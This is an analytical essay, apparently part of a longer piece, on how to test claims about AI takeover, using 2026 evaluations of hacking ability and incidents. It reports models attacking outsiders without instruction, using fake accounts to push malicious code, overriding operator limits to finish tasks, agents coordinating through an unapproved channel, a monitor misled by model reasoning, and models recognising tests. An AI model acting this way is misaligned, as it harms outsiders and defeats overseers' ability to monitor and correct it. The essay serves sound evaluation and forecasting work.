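| More capable systems are coming | How fast models improve on a fixed set of tasks | Whether they will ever reach the level that counts as "sufficiently capable" |
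| Some will act against their operators | What current models do when a rule stands between them and a goal | What a model would do if it were confident of winning |
| Defences will stop working | Whether a defence that stopped one generation stops the next | Whether any defence would stop a system far beyond those that exist |
| The failure will be final | How long people take to notice and repair today's failures | Whether anyone could recover from a failure by a much stronger system |

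How much a test could settle depends on where people disagree. Suppose a pessimist and an optimist give these invented estimates, each assuming that the claims above it are true:

| Claim | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| More capable systems are coming | 95% | 90% |
| Some will act against their operators | 80% | 30% |
| Defences will stop working | 90% | 60% |
| The failure will be final | 80% | 20% |
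| All four | 55% | 3% |

If tests persuaded the optimist to accept the pessimist's 90% for defences, her total would rise only from about 3% to 5%. If she accepted his figure for the chance that the failure would be final, it would rise to 13%. Defences are the easiest of these factors to test, but they account for little of the disagreement between the two.

### How quickly abilities grow

People can track whether more capable systems are coming by giving successive models the same tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models could finish alone had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling time had shortened. If the length doubles every four months and today's best model can finish a one-hour task, the best model a year from now will be able to finish an eight-hour task.

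The institute measured this on a narrow set of tasks. It also found that models do better when testers let them use more computing power, so their measured ability depends partly on how much testers allow. The trend can't show that anyone will build a superintelligence, but someone who expects the trend to stop can predict when, and we can check that prediction.

### A prediction with a date and a grade

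The claim "A defence that stops this generation will fail against a later one" has no deadline and doesn't name the defence. A better version would be: "No current model has broken into this network in 20 attempts. By the end of 2027, a new model with the same tools and starting access will break into it in at least half its attempts."

People can then assign probabilities to the prediction and score them. One common measure is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose the pessimist gives this prediction 90% and a sceptic gives it 40%. If the network falls, the pessimist scores 0.01 and the sceptic 0.36. If it holds, they score 0.81 and 0.16.

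A reader who began undecided between the two should put the chance that the pessimist has the better theory at 69% if the network falls and 14% if it holds. She should change her mind more if it holds, because the pessimist was so sure it would fall.

Two of the institute's tests in 2026 come close to this. The first used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. Counting steps can show a defence weakening before any model completes the attack.

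Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. With samples this small, two equally able versions that together succeeded nine times would show a gap at least this large in the later one's favour about 18% of the time.

The second test was much harder. Experts spent five months building its network, called Zero Energy, and did not deliberately plant a way in. The institute expected it to hold out for some time (Faisal, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, 2026). On 1 December the institute announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes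 All 12 Tests*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

So a defence that stopped one generation failed every time against the next. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12. Anyone who had named Zero Energy and predicted this in advance would deserve credit. The institute's expectation was wrong, but we can't grade it because "some time" is neither a date nor a probability.

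One network is also a poor sample of defences. Testers build these simulations to measure progress and make new ones when the old ones become too easy, so the simulations we hear about are likely to be ones whose defences fail. A fairer test would use a list of defences fixed beforehand, including some that the pessimist expects to hold.

### Ability without intent

The institute made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three differences: the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start.

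When test conditions favour the attacker, a failed attack is more informative than a successful one. If a burglar can't open a safe after the owner has let him into the house, he probably couldn't open it if he had to break in first. If he does open it, we still don't know whether he could have got into the house on his own.

Another test suggests that the missing defenders matter. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, but on evasion they scored 52% and 51%. If the newer model is no better at evading defenders, its advantage might shrink on a guarded network. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, yet Zero Energy fell even though its designers had hardened it. The head start and the choice of targets may each explain part of the difference.

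The institute had told the models to break in, so none of this shows what they would do if left to themselves. The December result is evidence that defences stop working as models improve, but not that any model will act against its operators.

### What the 2026 incidents say about intent

Cases in which models attacked people nobody had told them to attack are better evidence about intent. In late July the institute tested models with internet access and without their usual safeguards. The models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts, according to the institute's technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

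In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press them to accept it. The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no harm. The institute acknowledged that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

Anthropic had similar trouble. In September it published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the exercises and left them connected.

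The most alarming reading of such incidents is that the models have hidden goals and were only pretending to think the targets were simulated, while the mildest is that they made an honest mistake. In July Anthropic leaned towards the mildest reading because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind and said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

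In experiments, Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its task and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the setting was real hardly affected what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, did much the same for the institute's incident, using a simulation so that nobody could be hurt. They added up to 16 statements to the model's notes indicating that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. With all 16 statements, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, although when asked directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

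The model's bad arguments all favoured the conclusion that let it carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the assigned task.

That is quite different from a hidden goal, and other findings count against the most alarming reading. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that models had coordinated, pursued anything beyond the task or tried to escape oversight. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real, although it kept going in most reruns.

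Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, who investigated the Hugging Face break-in for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had coordinated through an unapproved message board. But the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

It is less reassuring that Mythos 5 was more likely to admit that it might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. And when Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. This is a problem even if the model did not intend to fool the monitor.

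The incidents support a modest version of the claim about intent, which is that a model trying to finish a task will sometimes override limits its operators care about. That may be enough for the circumvention claim, since any safety measure that blocks a task gives such a model a reason to look for a way around it. The incidents support a warning of extinction much less, because few tasks require an AI to disable everyone who could stop it. That warning also depends on something like Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, which nobody has tested.

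### Lessons from a chimpanzee

In the 1970s several teams tried to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird", and some researchers concluded that she had invented a name for it. But she may have just seen water and then a bird. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied film of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs copied what his teachers had just signed.

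Summerfield and colleagues (2025), several of them at the AI Security Institute, argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on whether AIs "scheme", or secretly pursue goals their developers don't want, was making the same mistakes. They said that researchers relied on striking anecdotes, often lacked a proper comparison condition, and had no clear theory of what would count as scheming. By using words such as "pretends" and "wants", researchers also assumed part of what the studies were supposed to find out. Summerfield and colleagues didn't deny that an AI might scheme.

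One reply is that a single anecdote can establish an existence claim. The July incident shows that a model can attack a stranger without instructions to do so, but we can't learn from it how often this happens or why.

Later studies have also answered some of the objections. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. This measure can be understood without deciding whether a model wants anything. The rate was 60% for Mythos 5 and 0% for two of the others.

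The criticism applies more strongly to the phrase "motivated reasoning", because it describes a motive. Anthropic notes that a model may instead have picked up a habit of assuming it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure, since many of the company's training exercises are simulations.

Researchers can partly distinguish motivated reasoning from mere habit. A habit should show up whether or not it helps the model finish its task. But when Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs without the rest of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system, which favours motivated reasoning. The evidence still relies on what the models write, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how anyone could verify this.

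### Good results from a model that recognises the test

Anthropic's newer models did far better in the institute's 100 scenarios. Claude Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, while Opus 5.5 never did so in 300 runs. Better training is the obvious explanation, but these models also suspected that someone was testing their behaviour much more often than Mythos 5, which had considered this in only 2% of runs.

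Suppose a badly behaved model would attack in 10% of the runs it classified as real, and never in a run it recognised as a test.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance that 300 runs show no attack |
|---|---|
| None | Less than one in a trillion |
| 95% | 22% |
| 99% | 74% |

How much 300 clean runs show depends on how often the model recognises tests. They almost prove that it isn't this kind of model if it never recognises a test, but they show very little if it recognises 99% of them, because it would probably have had a clean record anyway. The ministry had the same problem with a careful spy, but here researchers can get some idea of how often the model recognises tests by reading what it writes and asking it what the test is for.

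XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why the newer models behaved better. Anthropic has some evidence of real improvement. In a separate test, adding exercises designed to teach a model appropriate limits reduced biased reasoning. The institute's researchers say they can't confidently credit training, because the models also became more aware of being tested. Better training and better test recognition could each account for part of the change.

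A bad result can also be weaker evidence if the model recognised that it was in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of them it correctly stated that the responses it received were fabricated, so it might have behaved better with real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, because in the July incident Mythos 5 also said, wrongly, that its target was simulated.

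### From weaker systems to stronger ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from stand-in tests, on today's models or on artificial ones. For example, Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's ordinary models did. One kind of bad training can therefore produce the behaviour, but the experiment can't show whether a future developer will train a model that way by accident.

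Predicting how stronger systems will behave from tests of weaker ones relies on an untested assumption, whether people expect the problem to get worse or better. Results from the institute's scenarios can be used to support either view. OpenAI's successive models tried to deliver malicious code in 0%, 7% and 32% of runs, which suggests that greater ability makes the problem worse. The rate for Anthropic's models rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5 and then fell almost to zero, which suggests that developers can fix it. In a separate study of cheating in hacking tests, the AI Security Institute found that every model cheated sometimes, with no clear trend as models became more capable. It concluded that training matters as well as ability.

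A stronger system may also differ from weaker ones in a way that tests on the weaker ones can't reveal. The AI Security Institute tested whether three earlier Anthropic models would sabotage safety research and found no sabotage. But it warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. Weak models rarely have reason to be confident, so more tests on them can't rule out this possibility, though the possibility alone isn't evidence that stronger models would attempt sabotage.

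People can still test how well this kind of extrapolation has worked so far by using results from older models to predict how the next one will behave, then checking the prediction. GPT-5.6 Sol never got in on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra always did, although their scores of 94% and 100% on Irregular's simulated network attacks might have led a forecaster to expect a small difference. If forecasts fail this badly over a single generation, we should trust them less over ten. Accurate forecasts over many generations would be a reason to trust them more, but the step to a system that could overpower everyone would remain untested.

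### How quickly people notice

The claim that a failure would be final is the hardest to test. But people have to notice a failure before they can undo it, and we can measure how long that takes. The institute's security staff noticed the July activity on its fourth day. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January, and nobody identified it until August. An earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

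Nothing irreversible happened in those seven months, but the delay is evidence against the idea that people will promptly notice and correct each mistake. Developers could test this more safely by planting harmless imitations of an attack in their own records and timing how long their staff take to find them. A stronger system might hide its attacks better, so we should treat the measured delay as a minimum.

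### What each side could commit to

Herley's remedy of stating the conditions beforehand works for both sides. Anyone who makes the circumvention claim needs to specify the defences, the attacker's tools, the deadline, and how capable a model must be before they expect it to hide from its operators. If they expected concealment by 2026, they should be less confident now, because Anthropic found none in its four incidents.

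Anyone who, like Barnett and colleagues, trusts developers to fix problems as they arise needs to say how many unnoticed or recurring faults would change their mind.

The pessimist might sign this:

> On 1 January 2027, independent testers will choose ten different defences, each of which has stopped every available AI model in at least 20 attempts. By 31 December 2027, newer models given the same tools, time and starting access will have broken at least seven of them. My current estimate of the probability that defences fail as models improve is 90%. If the newer models have broken three or fewer, I will publicly lower that estimate to below 50%.

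And the optimist might sign this:

> During 2027, outside auditors will search the records of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every three months. They will find no case in which a model attacked an outsider and the company took more than 30 days to notice. When a company says it has fixed a serious fault, its next model will show that fault at less than a tenth of the old rate, in tests that the model rarely recognises as tests. If either prediction fails, I will stop citing the record of corrected mistakes as a reason to keep building stronger systems.

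Under the pessimist's promise, neither side has to concede much if the number of broken defences falls between three and seven. The optimist's promise is stricter, because one overlooked attack would break it. The incident that Anthropic overlooked from January to August would have broken it in 2026.
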